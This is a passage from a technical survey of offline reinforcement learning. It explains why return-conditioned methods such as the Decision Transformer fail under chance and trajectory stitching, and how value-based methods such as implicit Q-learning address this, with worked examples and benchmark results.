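The clustering is the weak point because it depends on a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and adversarial training can be sensitive to its settings. If the clustering fails, the label again depends on luck. Paster and colleagues tried several settings on the gambling task and found that policies did worse when the clusters helped the other network to predict the outcome.

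### Dichotomy of Control: a label without luck

Yang and colleagues point out two further limitations of ESPER. Its clustering removes information about random next states but not about random rewards. It also gives the policy only an average return, so two behaviours with the same average become one target. For example, if some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others pass it on the right, with equal average returns, the policy may mix their actions.

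Dichotomy of Control, the method they propose, gives the policy a learned code z instead. An encoder computes z from the trajectory, including its future, and the policy learns to predict the recorded actions from the history and z. The training problem has two constraints at every step:

MI(rₜ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

MI(sₜ₊₁ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The code is allowed to contain information about the agent's later actions, but not about the next reward or state beyond what the history and current action already provide.

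The algorithm enforces the constraints approximately. It trains an additional network to distinguish the actual reward and next state from random alternatives, and it penalizes the encoder when z helps that network do so.

Two more learned components replace the user's choice of a target. One generates plausible codes for the starting state, and the other estimates the average return V(z) for each code. At run time, the algorithm samples many codes and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate. In the two-action example, a code can stand for "gamble" or "play safe" but not for "gamble and win". The estimates are therefore 0.75 for gambling and 1 for playing safe, and the algorithm chooses the safe action.

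Yang and colleagues prove that V(z) then equals the expected return the policy achieves with z. The proof assumes that the constraints hold exactly, the networks fit perfectly, and rewards and transitions in the data follow the same probabilities as in the environment. If the probabilities of what follows depend only on the present state and action, the result also holds for a policy without memory. The result does not conflict with their counterexample to the earlier theorem, because it requires only the expected return to match, not the set of trajectories.

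Dichotomy of Control tests its method on the third example above, with ε between 0.1 and 0.5 and 1,000 recorded actions. The method came close to the best possible result at every value of ε, while return conditioning and filtered cloning chose between the two actions at random. Filtered cloning fails for the same reason as return conditioning, because both select the episodes with a return of 1.

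A second test used FrozenLake, a small grid world in which the agent sometimes slips sideways. The logs contained 100 episodes from a trained agent, with random actions mixed in. When 30% of the actions were random, the Decision Transformer and Dichotomy of Control performed similarly. At 50%, Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipperiness. At 70%, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still learned reasonable policies. When most recorded actions are good, copying them works even if the labels are misleading, so the advantage of Dichotomy of Control depends on the quality of the data as well as on chance.

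The comparison also included a variational autoencoder, a model that limits the total information in its code without separating the agent's choices from luck. On simulated robots with random disturbances, both this model and Dichotomy of Control generally did better than the Decision Transformer. Dichotomy of Control helped more on the harder tasks, such as controlling a humanoid.

Removing luck from the label guarantees that the prediction is reliable, but not that the policy is optimal. The algorithm can only choose among the behaviours that its codes represent, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it still has trouble combining parts of poor trajectories into a better one.

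### Optimism bias and worst-case planning

A planner can make the same mistake without being given a target return. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a choice between an action that gives a return of 10 or −10 and one that gives 6 or 4, each with equal probability, so the averages are 0 and 5. A Decision Transformer given a target return of 10 takes the first action. So does the Trajectory Transformer, a model that predicts whole trajectories and searches for the one with the highest return, because it searches over outcomes as if it could choose them. Villaflor and colleagues call this preference optimism bias.

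Their remedy, the SPLT Transformer (for "separated latent trajectory"), trains one model of the agent's behaviour and another of the world's response. Each has a small set of codes, representing for example cautious driving or a car ahead that brakes. The planner predicts the return R̂ᵢⱼ for every behaviour i and response j, up to 256 combinations in all, and chooses the behaviour that achieves

maxᵢ minⱼ R̂ᵢⱼ

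The first test used a simple simulation. A car follows another that brakes hard half the time and speeds away otherwise, and the following car has no advance information about which will happen. The reward is the distance travelled, with a penalty of 100 for a crash.

| Method | Average return | Episodes without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, maximum recorded return | 28.5 | 50% |
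| Decision Transformer, best controller's average return | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Plain cloning | 58.0 | 100% |
| SPLT Transformer | 78.5 | 100% |

Asking for the maximum return caused a crash every time the leading car braked. A lower target prevented the crashes but made the car too cautious when the road was clear. No fixed target suits both cases, because the achievable return depends on what the other driver does.

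The results were less clear in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator. On unseen routes in dense traffic, the SPLT Transformer completed 96.3% of its trips, while the Decision Transformer completed 92.0% with the maximum target and 96.0% with a tuned target. Implicit Q-learning, which relies on a learned critic, completed 99.0%. On a harder set of routes, the tuned Decision Transformer had the highest average driving score, at 70.4, followed by the SPLT Transformer at 68.5 and implicit Q-learning at 66.5. These scores varied widely between training runs.

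Planning for the worst case makes the agent pessimistic instead of optimistic, so it does not maximize the expected return. The agent chooses the safe action in the two-action example, but it would still do so if the gamble paid 3 nine times out of ten, for an average of 2.7. This caution may be reasonable for a car. Yang and colleagues add that the learned codes can still contain information about chance events. The encoder for the agent's behaviour takes the whole trajectory as input, including the environment's responses, so it can record good luck as part of the agent's driving style.

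### What later work leaves in place

Improving the network does not correct the labels. The Decision Transformer variants that Wang, Liu and colleagues built in 2026 kept the observed return-to-go, so a lucky game and a well-played one still received the same label. This may explain why the variants did not improve results on 2048. Štrupl and colleagues' 2025 guarantees for repeated training do not cover environments where luck has a large effect. Conservative Q-learning, which Bhargava and colleagues recommend for poor data from such environments, avoids the labelling problem because its critic estimates a mean return.

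### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A related error can occur even without conditioning on a return. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. The log records the chosen box and its contents but not what the expert knew.

A sequence model trained on this log assigns probability 1/2 to each box and predicts a prize after either choice. This is correct for the expert, whose choice reveals where the prize is. If the model chooses a box itself, it still predicts a prize with certainty, though the true chance is 1/2, because it treats its own random choice as evidence of the prize's location. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. A language model may make the same error when it guesses a fact and then conditions on that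 guess as if a knowledgeable writer had written it.

Their solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, written do(a), instead of ordinary observations. If θ is the location of the prize, then

P(θ | a) = 1 for the chosen box, but P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2

The model can still learn from what it observes in the box. Applying this rule requires knowing which variables influenced the expert's choices, and the log alone may not contain that information.

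The self-delusion arises only when hidden knowledge influenced the recorded actions, and observing the location of the prize would remove it. The two-action example involves no hidden knowledge, because the behaviour policy chose without knowing whether the gamble would win. A model of those data correctly predicts that a gamble wins one time in four. The error arises only when the user conditions on a return of 3, and it would remain even if the agent observed everything that existed at the moment of choice.

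Ortega and colleagues also connect the two errors, arguing that choosing a target return is itself an action and that conditioning on it can give false information about a hidden variable. Suppose the gamble's result were fixed before the choice but kept secret. Asking for a return of 3 would then make the model act as if the result were known to be a win. Treating past actions as interventions does not help, because the false information comes from the target.

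Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe another error, predictor-policy incoherence, which concerns the agent's own future behaviour. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds earn 1, a heart on the first turn earns 1 with probability 1/2, and every other sequence earns 0. In data from random players, a first diamond leads to a reward only a quarter of the time, because most players then choose a heart. A policy conditioned on success therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. Yet after a first diamond, this policy would always choose two more and win. It usually avoids the better opening because the data come from players less competent than the policy itself.

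Chance makes the error harmful here. The policy wins two thirds of its games, and all its losses come from the random result after a heart. If both openings could lead to a certain win, the conditioned policy would win every game, however it divided its choices between them.

Douglas and colleagues prove that when the reward is either 0 or 1, repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions and conditioning on success each time corrects this error. In the card game, the probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Retraining also removes the self-delusion, because the new log contains the model's own wrong guesses. Retraining does not help a user who keeps asking for 3 in the two-action example.

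## Combining parts of different trajectories: a failure without chance

Return conditioning can fail even when every action has a deterministic result. All the right decisions may be in the log but spread over different episodes, none of which has a high return. Stitching means combining the good parts of different trajectories into a better one that is not in the log. Methods that label each action with the return of its own episode are poor at stitching, while dynamic programming does it routinely because it works backwards from the values of later states. Most repairs to the Decision Transformer therefore reintroduce some form of value estimate.

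### Two routes and one junction

Suppose a traveller goes from a start S to a junction X by one of two roads. The hill road gives a reward of −3 and the valley road gives −1. From X, a bridge leads to the goal with a reward of −1, and a track leads into a swamp with a reward of −10. The log contains two routes in equal numbers: the hill road followed by the bridge, with a return of −4, and the valley road followed by the swamp, with a return of −11. Nobody took the valley road and then the bridge, which would have given a return of −2.

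| Decision | Recorded return-to-go | Value if the best action follows |
|---|---|---|
| At S, hill road | −4 | −4 |
| At S, valley road | −11 | −2 |
| At X, bridge | −1 | −1 |
| At X, swamp track | −10 | −10 |

A policy conditioned on a return of −4 takes the hill road. If it is conditioned on −11, it takes the valley road and then, with a remaining target of −10, enters the swamp. No recorded route from S had a return of −2, so the data don't determine what the policy does when conditioned on −2. Weighting actions by their recorded returns also favours the hill road, at any temperature. Adding more copies of the same two routes would not change these results.

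Dynamic programming first gives X a value of −1, since the bridge is available however the traveller arrived. The valley road is then worth −1 − 1 = −2 and the hill road −3 − 1 = −4. The value of the valley road therefore reflects what was learned about the bridge on the hill route, because it is calculated from the value of X. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez, 2022) uses a similar map to motivate its fix for this failure.

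A user could obtain the best route by requesting −11 at S and −1 at X, but this requires knowing in advance where to switch, and it breaks the usual rule that the target changes only by the rewards received. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a two-step example in which a policy that follows the usual rule never earns any reward from the start state, even with unlimited data. They add that conditioning on the history can make the problem worse. On the map, every training trajectory that arrives by the valley road continues into the swamp, so a Decision Transformer with that road in its history might fail even with the switched request.

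### Return coverage and the horizon

The log above mixes travellers with different habits. If a single policy had chosen at random at both S and X, a quarter of the episodes would have returned −2, and requesting −2 would work. But a policy rarely makes every good choice by chance in a longer episode.

Return coverage, the α_f in the bound for noisy environments, also determines how much data the method needs when there is no noise. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, apart from constants, limited data and an imperfect fit cost at most

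(C_f / α_f) H² [(log|Π| / N)^(1/4) + √ε_fit]

H is the number of steps, N is the size of the dataset, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and ε_fit is the error of the best of them. C_f is an upper limit on how many times more often the ideal conditioned policy visits a state than the behaviour policy does. The bound requires the coverage condition on α_f to hold at every state, not only at the start. Halving the first term requires 16 times as much data, and low return coverage scales up the whole bound.

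Their example of how low the coverage can get has four states and no randomness except in the behaviour policy. At the start, the agent chooses between two loops. Each repetition of the good loop gives a reward of 1, and the behaviour policy continues it with probability 0.1. Each repetition of the other loop gives a reward of 0.5, and the behaviour policy continues it with probability 0.5. An agent that leaves a loop receives no further reward.

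A return of k takes k repetitions of the good loop, with probability proportional to 0.1ᵏ, or 2k repetitions of the worse loop, with probability proportional to 0.5²ᵏ = 0.25ᵏ. The recorded episodes with a return of k therefore come mostly from the worse loop, and the imbalance grows with k. The good loop is the more likely source only for returns above H/2, which the worse loop cannot reach in the time available. The behaviour policy achieves such a return with probability at most about 10^(−H/2), which is about one in ten billion for an episode of 20 steps.

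Dynamic programming needs only examples of the separate transitions, because the loop works the same way each time. If the behaviour policy enters each loop half the time, one episode in twenty contains a rewarded step in the good loop. But the calculation must value later states assuming the best actions follow. Under the behaviour policy, the good loop is worth only about 0.11 and the other about 0.5, so using a critic that estimated those averages would also lead to the wrong choice.

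Filtered cloning has the same weakness as return conditioning, since it may have to keep an exponentially small share of the episodes. The guarantee for dynamic programming, however, assumes that the critic can represent the result of every update to its estimates. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find this assumption less intuitive than supervised learning's requirement of a good fit.

### Tests with neural networks

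A network might escape these limits by generalizing from low returns to high ones. To test this, Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving in a plane with a goal region in the centre. The log came from a random walk that drifted towards the top right, and they trained policies with three different rewards:

- With a reward that rose gradually towards the goal, the return-conditioned policies did well, but not as well as implicit Q-learning.
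- With a reward of 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere, they struggled.
- With an added ring of −1 around the goal, they never learned to achieve a positive return. The ring is larger than the goal, so a random walk that reached the goal had usually lost more in the ring than it gained.

They also built two stitching tests by adding a wall. In the easy version, some episodes moved up from the start and others moved from the left side to the goal. The RvS network, which reads only the current state and the target, did almost as well as the dynamic programming methods. The Decision Transformer failed completely, because every recorded history that began at the start continued to the top.

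The hard version added episodes that went right from the start, and the RvS network then did no better than filtered cloning. This suggests that in the easy version it had followed the most common behaviour until it reached states where the target was useful. TD3+BC, which combines the bootstrapped TD3 algorithm with a cloning penalty, also struggled in the hard version, so a critic did not guarantee success.

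The D4RL results fit the theory. Dynamic programming did far better than return conditioning on the AntMaze navigation tasks, where the behaviour policy is very random. Return conditioning did better on a pen-handling task with 25 human demonstrations. The demonstrations have high returns but cover few states, and TD3+BC was unstable on them. With 5,000 expert episodes of the same task, the dynamic programming methods recovered. Each result averages only three training runs, but the contrast between the tasks is large.

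### Q-learning Decision Transformer: relabelled returns

The Q-learning Decision Transformer leaves the Decision Transformer's training unchanged and corrects its labels. Yamagata and colleagues first train a critic with CQL. They then work backwards through each recorded episode and set

Rₜ ← rₜ + max(Rₜ₊₁, V̂(sₜ₊₁))

where V̂ is the critic's value for a state. The maximum keeps the recorded return unless the critic promises more. Because CQL keeps its estimates low, one that exceeds the recorded return is more likely to be right than one below it.

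In the map example, an accurate critic changes the valley road's label from −11 to −1 + max(−10, −1) = −2. Conditioned on a return of −2, the network now selects the valley road. The remaining target is then −1, and the network selects the bridge if it generalizes to a combination of history and target that was not in its training data.

In a six-by-six grid, Yamagata and colleagues recorded 100 random episodes and removed one that came close to the best return. The Decision Transformer scored 15.9, CQL 40.0 and the relabelled version 42.2. They also tested Maze2D, a set of mazes designed to require stitching. With a reward only at the goal, the scores were:

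| Maze | CQL | Decision Transformer | Relabelled | Relabelled with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

CQL learns discounted values, which are smaller than undiscounted returns, so taking the maximum of the two often discards a useful estimate. The last column shows results with the labels discounted as well. This closes most of the gap with CQL, but the large maze needed a different discount factor from the others.

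Relabelling did not help on six locomotion logs with rewards at every step. It averaged 53.6, compared with 55.6 for the Decision Transformer and 70.7 for CQL. When the experimenters moved all the reward to the end of the episode, CQL did very badly and the relabelled version usually scored close to the Decision Transformer. The exception was a walking robot's medium-replay log, where relabelling reduced the score from 51.6 to 29.6. CQL had overestimated most of the values there, and taking the maximum copied these errors into the labels. Making CQL more conservative raised the score to 46.9.

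### Elastic Decision Transformer: a shorter memory

In *Elastic Decision Transformer*, Wu, Wang and Hamaya (2023) vary how much history the model reads. They argue that an agent on a poor trajectory should discard its history, because it ties the agent's predictions to the way that trajectory ended, and that an agent on a good trajectory should keep its history, because it makes the agent's actions more consistent.

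To choose a history length, the model learns to estimate the highest return-to-go recorded after a given stretch of history. It uses expectile regression, a form of least squares that penalizes errors in one direction more heavily. In the paper's experiments, underestimates are penalized 99 times as heavily as overestimates of the same size, so the estimate ends up near the maximum. At each step the model tries several history lengths, keeps the one with the highest estimate, and predicts an action from that history and a high target return.

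Suppose the agent has reached X by the valley road. The estimate is −10 with the full history but about −1.09 from X alone, close to the better of the two recorded outcomes, so the agent drops the valley road from its history and takes the bridge. At S, however, the best recorded return is −4, and the agent takes the hill road. The method can switch to a better continuation once it reaches a state that has one, but it cannot credit an earlier action for leading to that state.

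The Elastic Decision Transformer's average score on six locomotion logs was 63.4, compared with 52.5 for the Decision Transformer and 66.7 for implicit Q-learning. Most of the gain over the Decision Transformer seems to come from varying the length of the history. Over eight logs, the elastic version's total score was 570.3, but it fell to 507.6 with the history fixed at 20 steps and 483.9 with it fixed at five, while the original Decision Transformer totalled 495.6. When one model learned to control four robots at once, the elastic version totalled 276.4 and implicit Q-learning 235.1.

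### Conditioning on the best return in the data

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary return-conditioned policy but chooses a new target at every step. Its method, reinforced return-conditioned supervised learning (R²CSL), sets the target to the highest return-to-go in the data from the current state at that step, so the target no longer has to follow from the previous one.

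They prove that, in a deterministic environment, the resulting policy does at least as well as any policy that starts with a target found in the data and then changes it only by the rewards received. With limited data, the method approaches this policy at the same fourth-root rate as ordinary return conditioning. The guarantee still requires the best return from each state to be reasonably common.

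This version also takes the hill road on the map, for the same reason as the Elastic Decision Transformer. It doesn't solve the two-loop example either. In a log of 1,000 episodes, the best return would typically be 2 or 3 in the good loop and about 4.5 in the other.

Liu and colleagues therefore add a relabelling procedure. Each pass works backwards through the recorded episodes and replaces a return-to-go with the current reward plus the best return-to-go from the next state, if that sum is higher. One pass gives the valley road its correct label of −2. They prove that after H − 1 passes the policy is optimal among those that use only recorded actions, again in a deterministic environment. They distinguish the procedure from dynamic programming because each pass uses only returns available from the previous pass. But dynamic programming also passes the best value backwards from state to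 state, and the relabelling procedure gets the same result by doing so in this form.

In practice a network has to estimate the best return. Liu and colleagues note that expectile regression can produce a return that never occurred, such as the −1.09 at X. They show that quantile regression, which uses absolute instead of squared errors, recovers the exact maximum under suitable conditions. Their experiments do not use the multi-pass relabelling. On nine locomotion logs, the small RvS network's total score was 491 to 524 with three fixed targets, 588 with expectile regression and 602 with quantile regression. The same change raised a Decision Transformer's score only from 673 to 688.

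The AntMaze results show the limit of choosing better targets. In one medium-sized maze, the RvS version scored at most 0.5 out of 100 and the transformer version at most 3.4. Adding a learned Q-function to the policy's training raised the score to about 50.

In the two-action example, asking for the best recorded return still leads to the gamble. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when outcomes depend on chance. The Q-learning Decision Transformer does not solve this problem either, because its maximum keeps returns that were high by luck.

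### Q-guided alignment of return tokens

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) presents Q-ALIGN DT, a method that uses a critic to control what the return token means. During training, it raises or lowers the return tokens by a random amount and compares the critic's values for the actions predicted with the original and changed tokens. If the higher return token produces the action with the lower Q-value, the loss adds a penalty. The penalty's gradient passes through the critic, so the policy no longer learns from prediction losses alone.

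The critic trains by bootstrapping, and its target uses the action that the policy would choose next if asked for a higher return. The paper proves that the critic stays close to the behaviour policy's values if the requested return is not raised. If the request is raised enough, the critic converges to the best values obtainable from recorded actions, under the proof's assumptions. An accurate critic trained with this larger request would value the valley road at −2 and the hill road at −4, so the penalty would push the policy towards the valley when a high return is requested.

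Q-ALIGN DT totalled 856.9 on the nine locomotion logs, compared with 685.4 for the Decision Transformer. The typical gap between the requested and achieved scores fell from 21.39 to 9.01. A transformer trained to favour high Q-values totalled 808.6 but had a gap of 34.22, because its returns tended to be high whatever the request. In a medium AntMaze task, Q-ALIGN DT scored 85.6 and the Decision Transformer 4.3. Q-ALIGN DT's critic for these mazes was first trained with implicit Q-learning, and stable results with sparse rewards still depend on such preparation, according to the paper.

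### Stitching without a critic

The repairs that improve the first decision on the map estimate the value of X and use that estimate to credit the valley road for the bridge. The long-range information again comes from a critic, or from a relabelling procedure that does the same job, rather than from the trajectory's label. Even if the final step is still supervised prediction, the critic's errors carry over into it, as they did with the walking robot's log.

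There are exceptions. The RvS network in the easy wall test stitched by generalizing, without any value estimate. The Elastic Decision Transformer and the one-pass-free version of R²CSL need only regression on recorded returns, with no bootstrapping. All three depend on the agent reaching a useful junction through its ordinary behaviour or through an action that already has a good label.

Another way is to augment the data by cutting both recorded routes at X and joining the pieces in every combination. The log then includes the route with a return of −2, which ordinary return conditioning can find. The new route is valid because what happens after X does not depend on how the traveller arrived. But 20 successive junctions with two exits each would produce about a million combinations, so a practical method has to choose which pieces to join.

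Published methods make that choice with a model of the environment. Wu and colleagues describe one by Hepburn and Montana, which creates better trajectories from parts of old ones and then clones them. It averaged 56.3 on the six locomotion logs, slightly above the Decision Transformer. According to Yamagata and colleagues, it also uses a learned value function, so it moves the critic into data preparation. Another method, best action trajectory stitching, builds a table of the logged states and adds short planned connections between them.

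## Implicit Q-learning: a learned value function supplies the weights

Most repairs to return conditioning add a value estimate to get the first decision right, whereas implicit Q-learning (IQL) starts from one. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) train a critic on a fixed log by bootstrapping, then train the policy by weighted cloning, with weights computed from the critic. The policy's loss has the same form as in advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and does not include the discount factor γ. The policy learns about distant rewards only through the critic's weights, one per recorded action.

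### Two earlier versions

Two methods from 2020 had already combined a bootstrapped critic with weighted cloning. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) designed AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic) so that robots could learn from logged data and then keep improving with new data. It uses AWR's policy step but computes advantages from a Q-function for the current policy instead of from recorded returns. On a simulated running robot, AWR and MARWIL learned about ten times more slowly than methods with a bootstrapped critic.

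*Critic Regularized Regression* (CRR; Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) trains a similar critic and uses it in one of two ways. One version weights actions exponentially by their estimated advantage, and the other, a filter, keeps only actions whose estimated advantage is positive. The filter did better on several simple tasks. On a humanoid running task, it kept only 10–12% of the recorded actions and scored 412, against 586 for the exponential weights and 382 for plain cloning. Wang and colleagues suspect that the filter left too little data to learn from.

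Both critics compute their training targets with actions that the current policy proposes, and the log may not contain those actions. Ordinary Q-learning has a worse version of this problem because its target uses the highest Q-value over all possible actions in the next state. That maximum tends to select unrecorded actions whose values are overestimated, and with a fixed log, the learner can't try those actions to correct the error. IQL evaluates only recorded actions during training.

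### Expectile regression

To do this, IQL needs an estimate of the best recorded action's value without taking a maximum. It uses an expectile, the same lopsided average that the Elastic Decision Transformer uses. The τ-expectile of a random quantity x is the number m that minimizes

E[ |τ − 1(x < m)| · (x − m)² ]

where 1(x < m) equals 1 if x is below m and 0 otherwise. Values above m therefore count with weight τ and values below it with weight 1 − τ. With τ = 0.5 the answer is the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the largest possible value.

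At junction X from the previous section, the bridge is worth −1 and the swamp track −10. If both are equally common in the log, setting the derivative to zero gives m = −τ − 10(1 − τ). The table also shows the result when only one traveller in ten took the bridge.

| τ | Value of X, bridge taken half the time | Value of X, bridge taken one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5.5 | −9.1 |
| 0.7 | −3.7 | −8.1 |
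| 0.9 | −1.9 | −5.5 |
| 0.99 | −1.09 | −1.75 |

Rarer good actions require a τ closer to 1. Kostrikov and colleagues note that a higher τ also makes the regression harder to optimize, so they tune it, using 0.9 for mazes and 0.7 for locomotion.

### Three losses

IQL trains a value function V, a Q-function Q and a policy π. Writing L^τ(u) for the lopsided squared error |τ − 1(u < 0)| u², the three losses are averages over the log of

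- L^τ(Q(s, a) − V(s)) for the value function,
- (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² for the Q-function,
- −exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β) log π(a | s) for the policy.

The first loss pulls V(s) towards the Q-value of the best recorded action. The second passes that value back one step. The third is weighted cloning, which doesn't affect the other two, so the policy can train alongside the critic or after it. In practice, IQL trains two Q-functions, uses the lower estimate, and caps the weights at 100. In this notation, the temperature β was 0.1 for mazes and about 0.33 for locomotion.

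Kostrikov and colleagues rejected applying the expectile directly to the Q-function's targets, which would require only one function, because a high target may reflect a lucky transition and not a good action. In the two-action example, the 0.9-expectile of the gamble's payoffs is 2.25, which would make the gamble look much better than the safe action. IQL instead trains its Q-function with an ordinary squared error, which averages the gamble's payoffs to 0.75. It then applies the expectile across the two actions' values, so V becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.975.

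Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best policy that uses only recorded actions. At a fixed τ, the critic can still rank actions wrongly. In the previous section's two-loop example, with time for 20 repetitions, the good loop is worth 20 and the other loop 10. At τ = 0.9, the expectile values are about 1 for the good loop and 4 for the other, because the behaviour policy rarely continues the good loop. At τ = 0.999, they are about 18 and 10, so the critic ranks the loops correctly.

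### One reward at the end of a maze

Suppose a maze has four junctions in a row. At each junction, the wrong turn leads to a dead end and the correct turn leads to the next junction or, at the fourth, to the goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, the only reward in the maze. The log consists of short runs in which both turns are equally common at every junction, and no run goes all the way from the first junction to the goal. Both turns at the first junction therefore always have a recorded return of 0, so AWR with recorded returns would give them equal weight.

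Suppose all of IQL's estimates start at zero, with τ = 0.9 and no discounting. Each pass updates the Q-values and then the state values. The Q-values of the correct turns change as follows:

| After pass | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 | Junction 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Through the first three passes, both turns at junction 1 have a weight of exp(0) = 1. After the fourth, V at junction 1 is 0.656. With β = 0.1, the correct turn then has a weight of exp(0.73) = 2.07 and the wrong turn has a weight of exp(−6.56) = 0.0014, so weighted cloning picks the correct turn 99.9% of the time. The loss term for the correct turn still contains only the first state, the first action and a weight. If γ were 0 in the critic's loss, the formula for the policy's loss would be the same, but the weights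 at junction 1 would always be equal.

The expectile matters more as the maze gets longer. With τ = 0.5, the critic learns the behaviour policy's own values, and the signal halves at every junction. In a maze with 20 junctions, the first correct turn would have a Q-value of about 0.000002, compared with 0.14 at τ = 0.9.

Kostrikov and colleagues ran a similar test in a small U-shaped maze where a quarter of all moves sent the agent to a random cell. The dataset contained one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. The behaviour policy's values fell to nearly zero far from the goal and produced a poor policy, while IQL with τ = 0.95 learned values close to the optimal ones.

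### The AntMaze results

The AntMaze navigation tasks were the main evidence for IQL in 2021. The logs for the medium and large mazes contain few or no near-optimal trajectories, so these tasks require stitching. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the two logs for each maze size.

| Method | U-shaped | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 50.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning, top 10% | 56.5 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
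| Decision Transformer | 56.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One-step RL | 62.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| AWAC | 53.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| TD3+BC | 75.0 | 6.8 | 0.1 |
| CQL | 79.0 | 57.5 | 15.4 |
| IQL | 74.9 | 70.6 | 43.6 |

One-step RL learns the Q-function of the behaviour policy and improves on that policy once. It was competitive on locomotion, with a total of 684.6 over nine logs against 692.4 for IQL and 672.6 for the Decision Transformer, but it failed in the larger mazes. AWAC is a more informative comparison because it uses the same policy loss as IQL. In the large mazes, AWAC scored 0.5 and IQL scored 43.6. This difference must come mostly from the critics, although the two implementations also differ in other settings. TD3+BC and AWAC both bootstrap, so bootstrapping alone was not enough to do well in these mazes.

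These figures are out of date, but researchers still report results on the original mazes. *Q-Flow* (2026) claims the best overall performance on them among recent methods whose policies turn random noise into actions in a series of steps. Much of the testing has moved to *OGBench* (2024), which adds harder mazes and data. Its giant maze is twice the size of the large one, and its "stitch" logs contain only short trajectories, as *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) describes.

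*Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a score of 91 on OGBench's single-task version of the large maze. The harder versions left far more room for improvement in the original 2024 tests, where the agent had to reach any of several goals. For one goal in the giant maze, the best of six methods succeeded 69% of the time with logs from a noisy expert. With the stitch logs, one method scored 3% on the same goal and the other five scored 0.

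### How much of the critic reaches the policy

A critic that ranks actions correctly is useful only if the policy learns the ranking. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested this step, known as policy extraction, separately from the critic. They trained critics in three ways and extracted policies from each in three ways:

- Weighted cloning, as in AWR and IQL.
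- Direct optimization, which adjusts the policy's action to raise Q(s, a), following the critic's gradient, and adds a cloning term to keep it near the data. They call this DDPG+BC.
- Sampling, which draws several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest Q-value.

The experiment covered eight environments and 15,488 training runs. Park and colleagues independently varied the amounts of data used to train the critic and the policy, and tuned the extraction settings for each combination. Direct optimization did about as well as weighted cloning or better in 15 of 16 pairings of task and critic. The table shows some of these pairings, averaged over all amounts of data. SARSA here means a critic for the behaviour policy.

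| Task | Critic | Weighted cloning | Direct optimization | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Running robot, exploratory data | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Kitchen | IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Large AntMaze | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large AntMaze | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot arm, camera images | IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

With exploratory data, the extraction method mattered far more than the choice of critic, except in large AntMaze. There, no extraction method worked well with a critic that had learned only the behaviour policy's values, as the maze calculation above would lead us to expect.

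Park and colleagues also found that more policy data always helped weighted cloning in a goal-conditioned AntMaze, whatever the temperature, while a better critic helped less. Direct optimization could benefit from either. They give three possible reasons:

1. Weighted cloning can only average or choose among recorded actions, while direct optimization can move somewhat beyond them towards higher Q-values.
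2. A few large weights can dominate training. An action with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e², so the policy effectively learns from a small sample and overfits. Training curves on the smallest AntMaze log showed this overfitting.
3. Every weight is positive, so weighted cloning can fall back to plain cloning when no state repeats in the log, as Kozakowski and colleagues had found for AWR.

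They advise always using direct optimization with a cloning term and never weighted cloning, which goes further than their evidence supports. Weighted cloning did better on the one task with camera images when paired with the IQL critic, and the study covered only continuous actions. With only a few discrete actions, an agent can compare their Q-values directly.

A policy that chooses good actions in recorded states can still choose poor ones in the states it reaches when it runs. In a second experiment, Park and colleagues let IQL agents keep training on new experience and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many environments, performance improved as errors fell on the states the agents visited, while errors on recorded states hardly changed. Adjusting each action along the critic's gradient as the policy ran, without further training, also improved results on many tasks.

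### Work on extraction since 2024

Some later methods try to keep weighted cloning and remove its first limitation. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) searches near each recorded action for one with a higher Q-value, then clones the improved action with an exponential weight. The policy can then learn actions that are not in the log, and the policy itself is still trained by supervised learning.

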